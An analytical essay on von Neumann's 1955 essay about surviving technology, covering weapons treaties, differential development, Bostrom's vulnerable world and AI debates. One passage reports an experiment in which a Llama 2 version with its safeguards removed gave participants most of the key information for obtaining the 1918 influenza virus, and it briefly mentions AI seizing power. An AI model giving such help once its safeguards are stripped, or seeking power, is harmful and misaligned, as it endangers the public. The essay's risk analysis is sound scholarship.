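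Von Neumann had written that nobody can ever "separate the lions from the lambs", because useful techniques and harmful ones are too closely related. The Biological Weapons Convention does not try to separate them with a list of forbidden germs. It forbids states to develop, make or keep biological agents of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification, so a laboratory may hold anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. This allows medical research to continue, but checking compliance would require inspectors to judge what a laboratory intends, and the convention does not provide any.

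The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its germ weapons programme, partly inside a nominally civilian pharmaceutical organization, Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Moscow did not admit to the programme until 1992. Von Neumann had predicted almost exactly this kind of case, in which a state hides a military project among useful techniques and gains from its rivals' restraint.

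Because of the Biological Weapons Convention, no government now admits to having biological weapons, which makes it harder for any state to recruit scientists, test weapons or threaten an enemy with them. But the convention has gone more than fifty years without a system for checking compliance. According to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), such a system was still under negotiation in August 2026, and a working group had five days of talks left before it had to report to the 2027 review conference. Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, argues that new measures must also cover threats to agriculture and materiel and threats that AI makes possible.

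Inspection can make a ban more effective, even without a world government. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has its own inspectors, who by 2023 had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile its members had declared. But Syria joined in 2013 and kept using chemical weapons, so even a ban with inspectors can fail against a determined government.

Von Neumann was wrong that bans must fail without a near-perfect authority. Bans can work when the harm is a side effect, substitutes exist, and cheating is visible and does damage slowly. His argument is much stronger for weapons that a state can make in secret and that could decide a war quickly.

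### Buying time

Bostrom's proposal, differential technological development, is less demanding than a ban. It means speeding up protective technologies and delaying dangerous ones so that the defences arrive first. He argues that the order matters even if people will eventually invent everything that can be invented. He would promote work on monitoring disease outbreaks and detecting secret weapons programmes. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg cites the Mohists as an early example of the idea. They were a school of thinkers in China's Warring States era who spread knowledge of defensive warfare to make attacks impractical.

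It is unclear who would pay for such a policy. Nielsen points out that safety is largely a public good, which markets undersupply. He thinks neither Bostrom nor the programmer Vitalik Buterin, who has proposed a similar approach called d/acc, has solved this problem. As one remedy, he considers taxing technologies for the harm they do to others, perhaps through "some sort of AI danger tax".

Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024) asks whether faster science is still good for humanity if it also helps terrorists to engineer viruses. Clancy thinks von Neumann would have us "muddle through". He replies that several years of differential development could be valuable if transformative AI is near, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Such AI might supply defences against engineered viruses, and a delay could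 keep the viruses from arriving before those defences. Clancy adds that von Neumann "seems to think" a delay of that length is feasible, though other readers take von Neumann's essay to mean that differential development is doomed.

The essay partly supports both readings. Von Neumann wrote that a separation of useful from harmful subjects would probably "diffuse into nothing in a decade", which implies, as Clancy says, that it might last for some years. But in the next paragraph, which falls between the two passages Clancy quotes, von Neumann added that a successful separation "would have to be enduring", unlike military secrecy, where a gain of a few years may be important. He therefore thought a delay feasible but inadequate, which is closer to the pessimistic reading.

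Von Neumann's verdict depends on his assumption, which Clancy rejects, that progress would keep producing new dangers and the world would never reach a date after which it was safe. On that assumption, a few years' delay would only postpone the trouble. If a strong defence is due within those years, however, delay would be useful, and the case resembles the military secrecy for which he made an exception. He also wrote only about holding back harmful technologies, not about speeding up protective ones.

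Forecasts that Clancy reports allow a rough estimate of how much a delay might reduce the risk. In a tournament on existential risks, the median expert put the chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1 percent of humanity at 1.22 percent by 2030 and 8 percent by 2050. The median superforecaster, a generalist with a record of accurate predictions, gave 0.25 and 1.5 percent. If the risk grows evenly over those twenty years, it rises by about 0.34 percentage points a year on the experts' figures and 0.06 on the superforecasters'. If a defence would end the danger on a fixed date, delaying the danger by five years would avoid a 1.7 percent chance of such a catastrophe by the experts' estimates and a 0.3 percent chance by the superforecasters'.

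A delay also does harm if it slows useful science. In Clancy's preferred model, the average dollar spent on science is worth about 70 times as much as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. He also describes a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which richer societies spend more on safety, so faster growth can shorten the dangerous period. Differential development avoids most of this harm only if its supporters can tell dangerous research from useful research in advance, and von Neumann doubted this was possible.

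### The abolition of war

Von Neumann thought it would be "much more satisfactory" to eliminate war as "a means of national policy". This would remove the motive for the most destructive uses of technology and leave the technology available. His wording recalls the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, whose signatories, including Germany, Italy and Japan, renounced war as an instrument of national policy.

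He doubted that the wish for peace would last. The practical arguments against war were stronger than ever, but he thought people also needed to feel revulsion at it, and the revulsion that followed the First World War had not survived the crisis of the late 1930s. People had often believed that the next war would be ruinous and had fought it anyway. In 1955 that belief was probably true, but he saw "no guarantee" that a real danger would restrain people better than a convincing appearance of one.

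The great powers have since avoided a third world war, but they still start wars, as Russia did when it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Even abolishing war would remove only part of the danger, because it would not prevent accidents, pollution or an attack by a private group with an engineered virus.

### The authority Bostrom asks for

Bostrom also considers these other dangers, and reaches a conclusion that von Neumann had dismissed. He argues that if the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, a general defence requires both far stronger policing of individuals and a global authority able to restrain states. As an example of such policing, he imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and software alerts officers to suspicious acts. He calculates that this would cost $140 per person each year, less than 1 percent of world output.

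Bostrom claims only that the hypothesis is one reason to build this, not that the world should build it. He acknowledges that such powers could entrench a tyranny or leave the world with a single point of failure. His reference list does not include von Neumann's essay, so he was not answering it.

Von Neumann inferred that a world authority could come only after states had settled their quarrels. Bostrom notes that his hypothesis allows for another route, in which a single superpower becomes dominant enough to impose order without anyone else's agreement. This possibility invalidates von Neumann's inference, but the attempt to gain such dominance could start the war that the authority is supposed to prevent. Creating an authority by agreement is slow. Bostrom himself observes that the superpowers lived for decades in fear of nuclear war and achieved only limited disarmament.

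Bostrom's practical advice is more modest. He suggests background checks in certain laboratories, a few closely watched suppliers of synthetic DNA, and a stronger Biological Weapons Convention. Von Neumann could have accepted all of these as small decisions, but the two men differ over whether such measures can ever be enough.

### Small decisions and irreversible errors

Von Neumann wrote that "for progress there is no cure" and that the only available safeguard was "a long sequence of small, correct decisions," made from day to day or year to year. He expected the world to need new political forms, but he declined to design them because most early guesses about the effects of technology are wrong. He named only the qualities people would need: "patience, flexibility, intelligence."

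The Montreal Protocol is a good example of the method, although it is also a ban. The original treaty required only partial cuts in CFCs, and its members tightened it as the science and the substitutes improved. The Ozone Secretariat reports that members adopted 22 decisions at their November 2026 meeting, including one to approve a new way to destroy waste gases and one to shorten a working group's meeting by a day. A ban that works may need decades of the day-to-day judgment that von Neumann presented as an alternative to bans.

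The method relies on being able to correct mistakes. The ozone treaty's negotiators could underestimate leaks from factories and fix the rule later, but nobody could correct a mistake that ended civilization. To illustrate with a calculation that is not in the essay, if each year carries a 1 percent chance of irreversible disaster, the chance of surviving a century is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. At 0.1 percent a year, the chance of surviving a century is about 90 percent, but the chance of surviving a thousand years is again about 37 percent.

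If the yearly risk of disaster stays constant, however small it is, disaster eventually becomes almost certain. But if the risk starts at 1 percent a year and halves every twenty years, the chance of never suffering the disaster is about 75 percent. Decisions must therefore make later years safer as well as get the world through the current one, and the essay offers no way to tell which decisions do that.

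Some safeguards also take too long to build during a crisis. Bostrom warns that a simple method of mass destruction could be used within days or even hours of its discovery, while treaties and monitoring systems take years. Day-to-day judgment would then come too late, unless earlier decisions had prepared for a danger nobody had yet seen.

Von Neumann's "most hopeful answer" was that humanity had faced similar tests before and seemed to have "a congenital ability to come through, after varying amounts of trouble". *Homo sapiens* has survived for about 300,000 years, which would have been extraordinarily unlikely if natural disasters had carried even a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction each year. But any species able to examine its record must have survived so far, so the record would seem encouraging to it.

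Humanity's record of surviving earlier tests is also weak evidence about dangers that began in 1945. Von Neumann opened the essay by saying that the old safety factor was disappearing, so the earlier tests differed in the respect he considered decisive.

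## How the essay has been read, and its use in debates about AI

Readers have disagreed about how gloomy the essay is. In 1955 Fortune told its readers that von Neumann had a mild "streak of the blues", which it called constructive pessimism and said did not hamper his creativity. When the magazine reran the essay in January 2013 to mark an issue about the future, its editors called it "characteristically pessimistic", without the word "constructive". The physicist Eugene Wigner, a friend, remembered von Neumann as a cheerful man and an optimist who "believed firmly in human progress" (quoted in Robinson, 2021, *Brilliant polymath, troubled person*).

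### From Fortune to the biographies

When the Fortune series became a book, Kirkus Reviews covered von Neumann's essay and David Sarnoff's article in a single sentence and misspelled von Neumann's name. A. H. Taub included the essay in the sixth volume of von Neumann's *Collected Works*, and *The Neumann Compendium* reprinted it under the heading "Science and Society". The Institute for Advanced Study's *Of Historical Note* reproduces the closing passage, and a website for a class on AI and humanity hosts a scan of the full text.

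Writers who looked back at the whole series mostly treated it as a lesson in bad forecasting. According to Brookings' *Technology's dominant role in our "Fabulous Future"*, the contributors missed the mark "almost categorically", and Morson and Schapiro (2015) made a similar point in The Daily Beast. The criticism is fair for von Neumann's forecast of free energy, but his main argument hardly depends on that forecast.

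Much of the recent comment on the essay comes from reviews of Ananyo Bhattacharya's biography *The Man from the Future* (2021). Scott Alexander, in *Book Review*, credits Bhattacharya with identifying existential risk as a theme that connects von Neumann's work on bombs, computers, climate and self-replicating machines. Alexander admires the essay's clarity but reads its ending as "the smartest man in the world admitting he's not sure what to do". This reading fits the essay, in which von Neumann wrote that it would be unreasonable to ask for a complete recipe in advance. Alexander is wrong that most of the essay concerns nuclear war, since the passage on climate control is about twice as long as the one on military instability.

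The historian David Nirenberg reviewed the same biography for The Nation in "The World John von Neumann Built" and was less forgiving about the essay's ending. He objects that von Neumann relied on "human qualities" without explaining how they could produce the politics that survival required. Nirenberg thinks game theory made matters worse. It assumes that people can rank everything they want, and that anyone who prefers a to b and b to c also prefers a to c, whereas real people waver and deceive themselves. Military strategists and later software companies built on this simplified psychology, which in Nirenberg's view "heightened the very dangers" von Neumann feared.

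The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, a close friend of von Neumann, had made a milder version of this complaint much earlier. In the obituary *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled that after the Second World War von Neumann had thought another calamity extremely likely and almost immediate. Ulam suspected that an "over-formalized game theory approach" had led his friend to expect too much rationality from history. Alexander gives the most alarming example, that von Neumann urged a pre-emptive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, apparently assuming that an opponent will always make the move that hurts you most.

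The criticism applies more to that advice than to the essay. In 1955 von Neumann doubted that practical arguments against war would restrain people "without the emotional counterpart", so he was not relying on them to reach safety through calculation. But Nirenberg is right that von Neumann named three qualities and offered nothing more.

### Checking the readings against the text

Two of these readers connect the essay with von Neumann's final illness, but he probably wrote it before he knew he was dying. Robinson dates it to the time when "cancer got hold of him". The French group Pièces et main d'œuvre, which is hostile to industrial technology, thinks that only the prospect of death made him at all reflective. Von Neumann had looked tired since 1954, but Ulam writes that an X-ray revealed the first signs of the disease in the summer of 1955. The essay was in Fortune's June issue that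 year.

Robinson also writes that von Neumann favoured geoengineering and thought it would unite nations more than the threat of nuclear war did. Von Neumann was excited by the "power over our environment" that climate control implied, but he never recommended using it, and he called making a new ice age or a new tropical age "not necessarily a rational program". He warned that the same knowledge would serve climatic warfare. He expected climate control to "merge each nation's affairs with those of every other", which could happen whether or not the nations got on. Near the end of the essay he put climate control among the possibilities that might prove "even more awful" than nuclear war.

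Von Neumann thought the Earth was too small for the effects of technology. He did not say it was too small to feed or fuel its inhabitants, and he expected supplies of coal and oil to grow. Ellenberg describes part of the crisis as humanity's demands "running up against the finite size of the earth", which wrongly makes von Neumann sound like a forerunner of later warnings about exhausted resources.

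The harshest reading comes from Pièces et main d'œuvre, which published Annie Gouilleux's French translation, *Pourrons-nous survivre à la technologie ?*, in October 2019. In the preface, the group calls von Neumann one of humanity's worst enemies and claims that his only answer was more technology, with peace imposed by fear of mutual destruction. He did reject restraint and write that technologies are "always constructive and beneficial, directly or indirectly". But he looked for safety in judgment and new political forms, and he saw no guarantee that fear of a real danger would control anyone.

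The group has a better point about responsibility. Von Neumann blamed the crisis on technology's relation to geography and politics, and the group replies in its preface that "technology" here means von Neumann and people like him. The group also quotes the physicist Richard Feynman, who said he had learned from von Neumann at Los Alamos that he need not feel responsible for the world he lived in. Von Neumann was serving on the Atomic Energy Commission when the essay was published, but it does not discuss what the people who build weapons owe to everyone else.

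### The "singularity" remark

Several readers connect the essay with a remark about a technological "singularity" that does not appear in it. In his obituary of von Neumann, Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. Alexander writes that von Neumann had coined the term a few years before the essay, and Pièces et main d'œuvre repeats the description of him as the "father" of the technological singularity. A blog article is titled *John von Neumann and the Original Vision of the Technological Singularity*.

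The evidence for this is one sentence by Ulam, who did not date the conversation or make clear which of the two men spoke of a singularity. He also did not put the words in quotation marks, although he had quoted von Neumann directly in the sentence before. Ulam (1957) told Robert Oppenheimer, then the director of the Institute for Advanced Study, that he had written the first draft "in haste" to meet a deadline, but expected to have time for changes.

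Mathematicians use "essential singularity" for a point near which a function settles towards no value, not even infinity. The function e^(1/z) has one at zero, because it takes every value except zero however close the complex number z comes to zero. If Ulam chose the term with care, he meant that nobody could extrapolate past the point. Infinitely fast growth would be a different kind of singularity, called a pole.

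Both the essay and the remark describe accelerating technology, but the essay predicts no such break. The limit von Neumann described in it was the size of the Earth, and his "most hopeful answer" was that humanity would come through. Neither text mentions machines more intelligent than people, which Pièces et main d'œuvre includes in its definition of the singularity. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who popularized the modern idea in 1993, said that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of ordinary progress.

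### Nielsen on artificial superintelligence

Among writings about AI, *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) uses the essay most fully. Nielsen worked on AI from 2011 to 2015 and later began to doubt whether such work was wise. His subject is artificial superintelligence (ASI), a system that could quickly learn to do nearly all intellectual tasks far better than people. He takes from von Neumann the claim that the danger of technological power "is intrinsic".

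Nielsen begins by arguing that as science advances, an ordinary person or a small group can do more good and more harm. He asks whether anyone will discover a "recipe for ruin", a simple, cheap procedure that a few people of ordinary education could follow to cause a catastrophe. Nobody knows of one today, but before physicists understood nuclear chain reactions, nobody would have guessed that bringing together two inert lumps of metal, each light enough to carry, could destroy a city.

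Nielsen then argues that ASI would probably speed up science and so bring such discoveries closer. Some of them might be "dominant", meaning extremely difficult to defend against no matter what other technologies exist. An ASI might also seize power for itself, but he thinks people who worry only about this miss the larger problem, which is how much power the system confers, whoever directs it. Even a perfectly obedient ASI could do enormous damage on behalf of a dictator or a group like Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that sought weapons to kill nearly everyone.

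This makes him doubtful about technical alignment, the effort to build AI systems that do what their users and society want. He expects that if some developers can build aligned systems, others will build dangerous ones as the know-how spreads and the cost falls. He cites an experiment in which the biologist Kevin Esvelt's group asked participants to find out how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus by prompting two versions of Llama 2, a model anyone can download. The ordinary version usually refused, but a version with its safeguards removed gave some participants "nearly all key information needed to obtain the virus". Nielsen acknowledges that they could have found the information in other ways, perhaps more slowly.

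He also fears that alignment speeds up the race, because well-behaved products sell better. Markets supply safety when customers can see the danger. Sales of the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet, never recovered after three of the planes crashed within a year, and rival manufacturers learned to build safer aircraft. Markets do much worse when the harm is slow, hard to see or falls on other people.

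The weakest step in Nielsen's argument is the claim that recipes for ruin exist. He acknowledges that he believes it mainly by intuition and asks readers to accept it as a premise, which he suspects physicists and chemists find more natural than economists do. He also notes that the claim is hard to argue for, because any route to disaster that a person can already describe in detail doesn't require a superhuman intelligence to discover. His case is therefore strong only for readers who already share the premise.

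Nielsen extends von Neumann's argument from states to individuals. Von Neumann feared what governments would do to each other, and an enemy can deter a government by threatening its territory and population. Deterrence offers little protection against a cult that wants everyone to die, because the cult has nothing comparable to lose.

Nielsen differs from von Neumann on remedies. He still recommends differential technological development, along with work on kinds of safety that no company has a commercial reason to supply. As a last resort he considers "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect dangerous projects without giving the watchers unchecked power. For instance, companies that make DNA to order could check an encrypted version of each customer's sequence against a secret list of pathogens. They could also keep encrypted records that an outside authority would unlock only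 if a new disease appeared. But people who work on defence can themselves carry out attacks, as the FBI concluded Bruce Ivins, an American army biodefence researcher, had done by sending the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001.

Nielsen quotes von Neumann's line about the lions and the lambs, but leaves out the prediction just after it that any separation would dissolve within about a decade. He uses the line against technical alignment, yet it counts equally against differential development, which also requires someone to separate useful technologies from harmful ones. Nielsen admits that this is difficult. His best reply is that civilization must solve the problem "over and over and over again" rather than once and for all, which resembles the long sequence of small decisions that von Neumann proposed.

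Von Neumann dismissed restraint as unrealistic, but Nielsen treats a "precautionary world", which would radically slow the most dangerous technologies, as a serious option that few people have tried to imagine in detail. He does not firmly choose between it and a "posthuman" future shared with artificial superintelligence.

### Other uses in writing on AI

Few other writers on AI do much more than quote the essay. Clancy calls it prescient and uses it to introduce a study of dangerous science generally. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Can we survive technology by John von Neumann*, presents it as an early work on global catastrophic risk. Rufus Pollock reposted the text with a one-line comment about the "Wisdom Gap". The essay seems to have played little part in the AI debates of 2025 and 2026. *For Progress, There Is No Cure*, apparently from 2026, takes its title from a line at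 the end of the essay. In it, the business speaker Peter Hinssen praises von Neumann's essay as a message of "hope and realism".

A post on the forum LessWrong, *John von Neumann on how to safely progress with technology*, quotes the closing passage and likens it to "what AI Alignment has been trying to do". The comparison fits researchers who test each new model and correct the faults they find, since they are making small decisions of the kind von Neumann recommended. It does not fit researchers who hope to find a method that makes every future system safe, because he thought the search for "automatically safe channels" must end in frustration.

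### How well the argument fits AI

Von Neumann's claim that useful and harmful techniques lie close together fits AI well. A model that can find a flaw in a program can help one person repair it and another exploit it. In one respect, though, AI is easier to control than uranium enrichment. Nothing in a centrifuge stops it from enriching uranium beyond the level a power station needs, but a company can train a model to refuse some requests and answer others. As Esvelt's experiment showed, this works only while the developer controls the model. Once people can download and alter it, they can quickly remove the refusals.

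AI also has worldwide reach, but the size of the Earth has little to do with it. People can copy software across a network in minutes, and a planet ten times larger would be no safer if the same network covered it. "Underorganized" therefore describes the problem better than "undersized". Geography still helps governments in one way, because training the largest models takes huge data centres, which stand on some state's territory and are subject to its laws. Nielsen expects this advantage to shrink as each level of capability becomes cheaper to reach.

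Von Neumann's worry about speed applies more strongly now than in 1955. METR, an organization that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how many hours a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on mostly software tasks, or growing roughly tenfold a year. If the trend continued for the two years it might take to pass a law, the tasks would become about a hundred times longer. A model that can complete longer tasks is not necessarily more dangerous, and the trend may slow. But by the time a legislature passes rules written for current models, developers will often have replaced those models.

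Von Neumann's assumption that people make the decisions fits AI much less well. He called technology "neutral all through", a means of control that serves any purpose. The computers he described carried out preplanned actions. AI agents now choose many of their own steps towards a goal someone gives them, and researchers worry that training may also give them goals nobody intended.

Von Neumann's argument begins with the claim that people can react only so fast, so faster technology is used to extend an operation's reach rather than to shorten it. Automated decision-making undermines this step, because an operation can finish sooner when software makes the decisions. Share-trading programs, for example, buy and sell in far less time than a person needs to read a price. Automation also weakens his remedy, because day-to-day judgment cannot correct something that is over in seconds.

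Nielsen would answer that an ASI could do immense harm whether or not it has an operator. That is true, but the choice of safeguard depends on whether a person or the system is making the decisions. Laws and threats can restrain the user of an obedient system, who may fear prison or retaliation. Nobody knows whether anything similar would restrain a system that acted for itself. Governments could still regulate the companies that build such a system, but they would have to get the regulation right before anyone switched it on.
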